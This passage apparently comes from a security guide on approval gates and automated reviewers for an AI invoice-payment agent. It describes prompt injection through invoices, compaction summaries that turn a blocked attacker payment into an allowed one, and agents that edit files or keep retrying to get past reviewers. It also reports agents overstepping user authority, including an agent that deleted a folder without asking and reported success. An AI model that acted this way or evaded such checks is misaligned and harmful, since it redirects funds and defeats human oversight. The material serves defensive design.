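AgentSys limits how much injected text can get through by having isolated workers read outside content and return only values in a fixed format. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78% with no loss of completed tasks. But a format check for account numbers will accept any well-formed account number, including the attacker's. Red Hat points out that strict formats can also remove context the agent needs.

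There is a mathematical reason why better reading cannot solve this. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, consider any check that sees only text, without reliable evidence of who wrote it. They prove that

```
P(accept genuine value) − P(accept forged value) ≤ D
```

where D measures how different genuine and forged documents look, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for completely distinct. If a forged invoice looks exactly like the supplier's real ones, D is 0, and the check must accept both equally often. A stronger model doesn't change this. The company needs evidence from outside the text, such as a digital signature from the supplier or an account number that staff have already confirmed by phone.

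Injected text can also do harm without any tool call. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and FIDES would still send it. In the invoice workflow, an invoice containing injected text might make the model write a reassuring summary for the person who approves the payment.

### Labels and policies can be wrong

Labels work only if they are assigned correctly. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That was a sensible way to study the mechanism, but it meant the labels covered every attack in the test. A company has no list of the attacks it will face. If it copied supplier accounts into its database years ago from unverified emails, for example, FIDES would treat them as trusted because they come from the database. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that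 the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

A correct label doesn't guarantee a sensible decision either. One AgentDojo task told the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Under FIDES, the agent judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

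Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. If a program stops with an error only when a secret number is above some limit, anyone who sees it stop learns that the number is above that limit. Narisetty and colleagues describe two leaks of this general kind that CaMeL's developers demonstrated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of the difficulty to Python features that make a program hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language instead.

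### Permissions after the history is summarised

Long sessions create another weakness, because the harness has a model compact them into summaries. Fei and colleagues studied how this affects systems such as Progent, which work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

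In one example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and the agent finds a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. The harness then compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. When Progent next derives its permissions, it treats the summary as the user's request and allows a payment to the attacker.

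The researchers had modified Progent for this experiment so that it derived a new policy for each request. Progent normally sets its first policy once per session, which would avoid the problem, but agents then completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% in the modified version.

Planted data was more dangerous than planted instructions, because the summarising models marked almost every instruction as suspicious but rarely marked an account number presented as an ordinary fact. In the main test, the user gave the landlord's correct account, and the agent then read an attacker's notice with a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of 320 cases, while policies based on the user's own words never did. A second model wrote stricter policies from the same summaries, but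 most of them still allowed the payment.

CaMeL was less affected because it attaches permissions to values instead of deriving them from the latest message. Even so, the attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking cases after compaction.

Fei and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent work from the summary while the permission system receives only the user's original messages. Each message carries a cryptographic tag that reveals any change, and the permission system denies every request if a message is missing or out of order. In 40 attacked sessions, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary, and the check took less than half a millisecond per request. In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's automated reviewer so that it no longer treats summaries as the user's words.

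An invoice agent can avoid most of this risk by starting a new session for each invoice. The five or so steps for one invoice will rarely fill a context window. The daily payment total is safe because the payment service stores it.

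## Which actions should wait for approval, and what should the approver see?

An action should wait for approval if a mistake would be serious and staff could not fully undo it. The approver should see what will change, how much money or data is involved, where it will go and where the request came from. Software must then ensure the agent carries out exactly the action the person approved.

### Six criteria for a gate

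Whether an action should wait for approval depends mostly on whether staff can undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for automating an action, explains that if an action can be reversed, an error leaves only the expense of correcting it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) says an action can be completely undone only if someone saved the earlier state, the person restoring it needs no one else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

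A change to a supplier's bank details can fail the last condition. If the database keeps the old account number, a clerk can restore it in seconds, but that won't bring back money the agent has already paid to the new account. Undoing an action can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of files that another person had since edited, they erased that person's edits every time.

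The other five criteria are:

- **Size.** A $50 mistake matters less than a $50,000 one, though the day's total counts too.
- **Outsiders.** A company can correct its own records, but it can't make a supplier forget an email.
- **Sensitive data.** A message that contains bank details or negotiated prices needs more care than one that confirms a payment date.
- **New commitments.** The subscription renewal described earlier would bind the company to a contract.
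- **Untrusted content.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking whether an instruction came from the person the agent works for or from something it read.

The last criterion is too broad for an invoice agent, because almost everything it does starts with an outsider's document. A more useful test is whether the action's effect depends on a value, such as an account number, that an outsider supplied and nobody at the company has verified.

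Users seem to care about some of the same things. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the demand for confirmation seemed to depend on whether an action was irreversible and visible to others. Demand was about the same for the task the researchers had framed as highest-stakes as for the low-stakes ones. The tasks differed in several ways, so the study can't show which property caused the difference.

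### Why "approve every write" is a poor rule

A rule that requires approval for every change an agent makes, but never for reading, would give staff many trivial requests because it treats adding a note to an invoice like adding a new bank account. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. The rule would also miss harmful reads, such as visits to web pages that leak data included in the web address.

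Waghmare and Sufi compared how often several rules would have paused an agent for approval, using recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two benchmarks.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions paused, out of 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before severe actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility and what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

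Under the last rule, once the agent has read any data, every action that could send data out counts as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule caught 11 additional attack actions, all because it treated web visits as possible disclosures. The recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the requests, so the results show where an agent would have paused but not how much harm a person would have prevented.

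The better rule did not reduce the number of requests. To reduce it, a company also has to let the agent complete some low-risk changes without asking.

### Three levels

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three levels by impact and reversibility. For the invoice agent, they could work as follows:

- **Act and log:** the action has no lasting effect outside the agent's own work.
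- **Act and notify:** the action has a real effect, but staff can correct it or have accepted the possible loss in advance.
- **Wait for approval:** a serious mistake would be hard to undo, the amount is above a set limit, sensitive data would leave the company, the action creates a new commitment, or it depends on an unverified value from an outsider.

| Action | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
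| Look up the purchase order for an invoice | Act and log | It changes nothing |
| Draft a reply to a supplier without sending it | Act and log | Nobody outside sees it |
| Put an invoice on hold because it doesn't match its order | Act and notify | A clerk can release it, but a long delay would annoy the supplier |
| Pay $1,840 to a verified account for a matching order | Act and notify | The daily cap limits the total loss |
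| Pay $7,500 to a verified account | Wait for approval | It is above the $5,000 limit |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Wait for approval | It would redirect every later payment |
| Renew the document-signing subscription | Wait for approval | It creates a new contract |
| Email a supplier a spreadsheet of past orders | Wait for approval | It could disclose other suppliers' prices |

The $1,840 payment is the most debatable entry. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes all movements of funds as irreversible, and AWS recommends stricter approval for financial transactions. A cautious company would therefore have a person release this payment too, at least at first. Letting the agent pay by itself is reasonable only if the company has decided it could bear losing a full day's cap.

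The company, not the agent, has to assign these levels. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives an example of why. Gemini 3 Flash was given an instruction that began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a folder. It carried out the instruction without asking for confirmation and reported success.

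A separate model that reads the same untrusted content should not make the final decision either, so AWS relies on fixed rules instead. Those rules can also use a request's time, its frequency and any recent anomalies. For example, a routine payment could need approval if it is the tenth to the same supplier in an hour.

Companies also can't simply copy the labels that tool providers supply, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own ratings of 481 tools, and for 61 tools the labels and ratings differed on whether approval was needed. Their ratings are not a reliable standard either. Sufi later reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals. One point of disagreement was whether to assume that outsiders would notice a change, so a company should write down its assumptions along with each level.

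### How a sound gate works

Suppose the agent reads an invoice saying that a stationery supplier has changed banks, and requests a change to the supplier's record. A sound gate would handle the request in these steps:

1. The harness suspends the tool call and saves a fixed copy of the tool's name and inputs.
2. It works out what the change would do, without making it, and prepares a summary.
3. It sends the summary to someone with authority over supplier records, who signs in with their own account.
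4. If that person approves, the harness ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of the tool and its exact inputs.
5. The approval works once and expires after a set time, such as an hour.
6. If nobody answers by the deadline, the harness passes the request to a second person. If that person doesn't answer either, it refuses the change.
7. Just before the change, the supplier database checks that the call matches the fingerprint and that the approval is still valid.
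8. The harness records the request, the decision and the result.

The approver might see something like this:

```
ACTION          Change the bank account of Harlow Stationery
CURRENT         Account ending 2291, verified 12 March
PROPOSED        Account ending 7740, never used before
EFFECT          3 unpaid invoices, worth $6,120, would go
                to the new account
SOURCE          A line in an invoice emailed on 4 June
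REQUESTED BY    The invoice agent; no request from staff
AGENT'S REASON  "Supplier has changed banks" (unverified)
ANSWER BY       5 pm today
```

The source and the unfamiliar account give the approver a reason to phone the supplier on a number already on file. The agent's stated reason comes near the end, marked as unverified, because the model wrote it after reading text that an attacker may have planted. Software should fill in the other lines from the saved tool call and the company's own records.

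*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a similar display for agents that manage computer clusters. The display shows the requester, the reason, the exact inputs and a preview of the change. AWS also recommends making the agent's reasoning and data sources available and highlighting the most important facts. Many commercial products show much less. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 production systems and found that some prompts give users no context for deciding whether to allow an action.

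The agent must not be able to approve its own request. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, requires that the agent's credentials never be enough to approve a high-risk change. The company also has to prevent the agent from accessing approval messages. If the harness emails an approval link to a finance mailbox that the agent can read, the agent might open the link itself.

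The agent also must not be able to change the action after approval. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the fingerprint prevents this, because changing even one digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint. But a fingerprint protects only what the inputs contain. If a person approves a payment to "the account on file" and someone then changes the file, the fingerprint still matches but the money goes elsewhere. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) addresses this by also saving the records that the inputs refer to, here the actual account number.

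In the same design, the agent can process other invoices while it waits for a decision. Invoices usually allow days for payment, so refusing by default does little harm. Approval is less practical when an action has to happen faster than a competent person can review it. The company then has to rely on enforced limits or leave the action to something other than the agent.

AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the response, the decision and any escalation. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) adds the call's inputs, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique identifier. With these details, an investigator can tell whether the rules failed to stop a bad payment or a person approved it.

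### Single actions, whole plans and time-limited grants

A person can approve one action, a complete plan, or a type of action for a limited time.

| What the person approves | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single action | Pay this $7,500 invoice | The person sees the exact effect | Frequent interruptions |
| A whole plan | Pay these 12 invoices, $31,400 in total | The person sees the combined effect | Some details may not be known yet |
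| A time-limited grant | Pay Harlow up to $2,000 per invoice until 30 June | Few interruptions | Nobody sees each payment in advance |

Of the 21 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent is working, mostly for one command or call at a time. Approving actions one at a time suits rare, serious ones such as changing bank details, but works less well for actions that are harmful only in combination. A person who approves ten payments separately may not notice that they all go to one supplier.

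Approving a plan solves that problem only if the plan is specific. "Read the invoice and pay the supplier" omits the account and the amount, the same gap as in the fixed plan described earlier. The invoice agent could instead read and match all of the day's invoices, then present a list of payments with every account and amount. If it later tries to pay anything not on the list, the gate should stop it. Devin, a coding agent, has two similar checkpoints, one for approving the plan and one for approving the finished code.

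Grants are convenient but tend to accumulate. According to Wang and colleagues, an "always allow" button is the most common way to reduce interruptions, and each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. OpenAI prefers grants that expire. AWS would limit each grant to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs, make it easy to revoke, and exclude high-risk actions or require people to reconfirm them regularly. The Harlow grant meets most of these conditions, but a grant to "make payments" would not, because it would remove human review from all payments.

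A company can also avoid some approval requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, where its mistakes do little harm. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that automatically allowing commands inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This works for actions such as reading an attachment, but not for payments, which can't happen inside a sandbox.

### When are two approvers needed?

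A second approver is worthwhile when one person's mistake or dishonesty could cause a large loss that the company can't reverse. For the invoice agent, the actions that need one include new bank details, unusually large payments, and changes to the approval rules or the list of approvers. Without a second approver for rule changes, one person could raise the $5,000 limit and then approve anything below the new one.

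The second person has to check the evidence separately. If two people each miss one false account in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the second approves because the first already has, the second approval adds almost no protection. For new bank details, one person could phone the supplier while the other checks the invoice and the payment history.

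The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a human approve high-stakes actions as well. But the same text may fool several agents built on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For high-risk actions, AWS also mentions approval through a separate channel, such as an app on the approver's phone, which helps if an attacker has taken control of the software the agent works in.

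### What a gate on sending cannot prevent

An approval gate on sending can't undo an earlier read of sensitive data, as OpenAI's example of the customer-case agent showed. Even if a clerk refuses to let the invoice agent email part of a payroll file, the salaries are already in the agent's context window, and the harness may also have saved them in a log or the agent's memory.

The agent could still put a salary in a payment's reference field. The recipient can read that field, and an approval gate on email would not catch the leak. The agent should therefore need approval before opening a file that sensitive, or have no access to it, since paying suppliers never requires payroll data.

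### What official guidance recommends

The two AWS documents disagree about minor changes. The security guidance calls for one person to approve even low-risk writes, while the reliability guidance lets the agent proceed with medium-risk actions and notify an operator. Under the security guidance, a person would have to approve every invoice that the agent puts on hold. That is close to approving every write, which is hard to reconcile with the same document's warning about rubber-stamping. The three-level approach in the reliability guidance is the better starting point.

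The Five Eyes agencies say a person should approve serious actions such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They would also require a person's approval for any request to delete logs, because the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did. Agents should not change their own privileges, and any authority that one agent passes to another should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

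IMDA, a Singapore government agency, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also says companies should regularly audit whether this oversight still works, because people tend to rely too heavily on agents as they become more capable.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices doesn't obviously belong to any of these, but one that screens job applicants could.

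Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use before the relevant date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

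The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice problems, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

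The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the systems, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

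The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who can click "approve" but is not allowed to refuse a manager's request would not meet that standard.

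## Do human approvers and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions?

When Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command, about six in seven approved it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked about eight in nine of the same commands. The reviewer did much worse in independent tests where the user's request didn't say what the agent was allowed to change. Almost all of this evidence comes from coding, so it is a weaker guide to how well a finance officer checks a few payments a day.

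### Approval fatigue

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs most commands or edits files. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of these permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

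Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex doesn't get tired, but it still approves 99.1% of the actions it checks, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

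Human approval can miss dangerous actions because users turn off the prompts or because the prompts don't show what a command will do. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

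*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company therefore shouldn't treat 200 approvals in a row as evidence that an action no longer needs an approval gate.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

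The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). The reviewer blocked all but 6 of the commands that the testers blocked, plus 800 that they approved.

| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the reviewer stopped alone (89.0%). People blocked 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed.

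The number of commands stopped depends heavily on whether the automated reviewer or a person makes the final decision. If the reviewer could only flag commands for a person to decide on, and people responded as they did in the study, they would have approved 800 of the 937 flagged commands and stopped 137. A warning would probably make people more careful, so the real number stopped should be higher. Still, letting one person easily overrule the reviewer could lose far more protection than that person's own checking adds.

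People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of it may reflect which testers got that far. Fatigue can't be the main reason people approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and none were risking a project of their own.

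### How the automated reviewer works

According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's current documentation, and the company's earlier engineering article, an action in auto mode normally passes through these steps:

1. The harness applies any permission rules that the user or company has written. A rule can allow an action, refuse it or require a person's approval.
2. The harness allows actions that only read data, and most edits to files inside the project, without further review.
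3. For everything else, a model acts as a fast filter and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the decision is still to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

Auto mode ignores very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run, because they would let dangerous commands run without review. For an invoice agent, a permission rule could send every change of bank details to a person for approval, while the automated reviewer judges less predictable actions, such as emails to suppliers.

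The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. For example, an invoice agent might write that a supplier had confirmed its new account by phone when nobody had called. Removing tool results keeps text planted in an invoice or web page away from the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was also worse at catching overeager actions when it received both kinds of text.

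The drawback is that the reviewer can't always identify where a value came from. If the user never mentioned a job number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The agent still has to read tool results, so a separate check scans them for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt but passes on the content. If the agent then acts on that content, the reviewer can stop the action.

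An agent can also delegate part of a job to a second agent, and the reviewer checks this at three points. It first examines the delegated task, because the second agent receives the task as if it came from the user, and an unauthorised job would look authorised from then on. While the second agent works, its actions pass through the same five steps. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer examines what it did, in case something the agent read redirected it. If the reviewer finds a problem, the first agent still gets the second agent's report, but with a warning attached.

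After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses for a person to decide. At launch, the harness ended the run if nobody was there to ask. Anthropic has since changed this so that the harness blocks the action but lets an unattended agent keep working. A company that runs agents overnight may want its own limit on blocks, because an agent that keeps trying other ways to do the same thing may eventually find one that the reviewer allows.

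### Error rates at launch

Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates in March 2026, when it described how auto mode worked. The harmless actions were real tool calls by its employees. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone later flagged it. The leaks were synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data, many of them disguised.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Full pipeline |
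| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower reasoning cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had correctly flagged. Anthropic chose this balance because users had been switching off the checks to avoid interruptions. A company whose agent makes payments could reasonably accept more false alarms to catch more dangerous actions.

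The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but also the least precise. It is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. An invoice agent's reviewer might likewise let the agent change Harlow's bank details because a manager had written "sort out Harlow's overdue invoices".

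Anthropic had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. The current documentation is stricter about consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For a force-push, for example, they have to name the branch it would overwrite, and saying "you can force-push" is not enough. Anthropic also says the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

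### What happens when the request is vague?

Two independent studies tested the consent problem using requests that left out some of the limits on what the agent could change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The researchers attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure of 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

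Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that stored the information. If a company kept its suppliers' bank details in a spreadsheet in the agent's project folder, the agent could change them in the same way. Of the actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

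*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 128 tasks in November to test newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the actions that went beyond the task's limits, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. In 132 of 143 such actions, however, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say to delete only the user's own.

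The researchers then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter reviewer could not have done. It also improved the agents' behaviour. When they repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no action outside those limits in 384 runs. The added statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct. A busy manager's statements would not always be, but "pay only invoices that match a purchase order, and only to verified accounts" is still much safer than "pay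 what's overdue".

Yang and colleagues gave each product's reviewer a stronger model from the same developer, but the number of missed dangerous actions did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer on the second review, which the harness treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

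The reviewers weren't consistent either. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions under the original requests three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that repeats a blocked request may therefore get a different answer.

The experiment also showed that withholding tool results can hide information reviewers need. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In tests that used the same procedure for several models, when the request stated the limits, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the search results and 4% with them. However, the experiment did not test planted text in the reviewers' input, which is the attack that withholding results is meant to prevent.

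Companies may be able to avoid this trade-off by giving the reviewer only facts from a reliable source. Anthropic lets a company's own software attach notes to a tool result for the reviewer to read. For a payment, the company could use a note to tell the reviewer when staff verified the account, without including any text from the invoice.

### Evidence from real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

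This supports the tester study with evidence from people working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Selecting flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate of serious harm in auto mode would look lower. Neither percentage estimates the rate of harm in ordinary sessions.

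Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

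Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could have tailored its changes to the other set. They show that extra context can help a reviewer catch attacks it wasn't adjusted for, but they don't show that the reviewer would withstand an attacker who kept adapting.

### Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, and its automated reviewer checks only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

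In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. Yang and colleagues' result for Codex was far worse because their requests left out the relevant limits. But even in one run that stated the limits, the Codex reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. A company would need to make the reviewer refuse any unauthorised payment, whatever the amount.

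OpenAI's testers misled the company's automated reviewer into approving commands. The *Auto-review* documentation describes the reviewer as a complement to good sandbox design and monitoring, and notes that it does not evaluate actions that stay inside the sandbox boundary.

Meta has automated a different kind of approval, the review of code changes before they join the main code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that changes approved by Meta's system, RADAR, caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. RADAR sends riskier changes to people, so the changes it approves should cause fewer incidents even if it reviews no better than people do. The result is therefore better evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes and approve them without taking up reviewers' time than that RADAR is good at catching dangerous ones.

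### Would a finance officer do better?

A finance officer might well do better than Anthropic's testers. The officer knows the suppliers, is responsible for the money and may see five requests a day instead of 50 in a session. A good approval request is also easy to read, whereas a coding prompt may show a command that few people can interpret. And the officer can phone the supplier to get evidence that the automated reviewer doesn't have.

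*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the closest study of non-coding work, gives some support to this. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel, spending and private data. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

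The two rates aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions and only 18 actions, so they had little time to tire. Some may also have liked the extra help, since 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Approving that call would count as a mistake in the study, but a real traveller might not mind it.

A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven oversteps and three actions that the task required. If the reviewer had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every overstep but also the three required actions. Leaving the decision to participants let useful work go ahead, but they also approved 46% of the oversteps.

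A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the oversteps they were asked about under these rules. A rule protected people only if it settled the decision without asking them again. A finance department that sets "ask" for every kind of payment would have the same weakness.

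Neither study measured how officers behave when they know a machine has already checked a payment. Automation bias could make them less careful, so the 943 blocks calculated earlier may be an overestimate for a combined system. Yan also cites older research that found that people overlook or misunderstand permissions and that repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial burden. Those findings make fatigue plausible outside coding, but they don't provide an error rate for invoices.

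Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People caught little in the study, but they were clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar project, and the recommendation concerns careful review of a few important changes. In March, Anthropic had acknowledged that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

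Some Anthropic customers divide review between people and auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call himself when a session affects production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Because Anthropic chose satisfied customers, these examples show how a company can combine human and automated review, but not how well the combination works.

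For the invoice agent, an automated reviewer could check routine emails and other low-risk actions, while the finance team approves new bank details and large payments. If the reviewer blocks one of these serious actions, overruling it should require a second person and a check with the supplier. The company can also test its approvers, as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending them fake requests that can't take effect. If the finance team approves 4 of 20 fake changes of bank details, the company knows that its human approval process needs improvement.

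## Which events should raise an alert, and what happens next?
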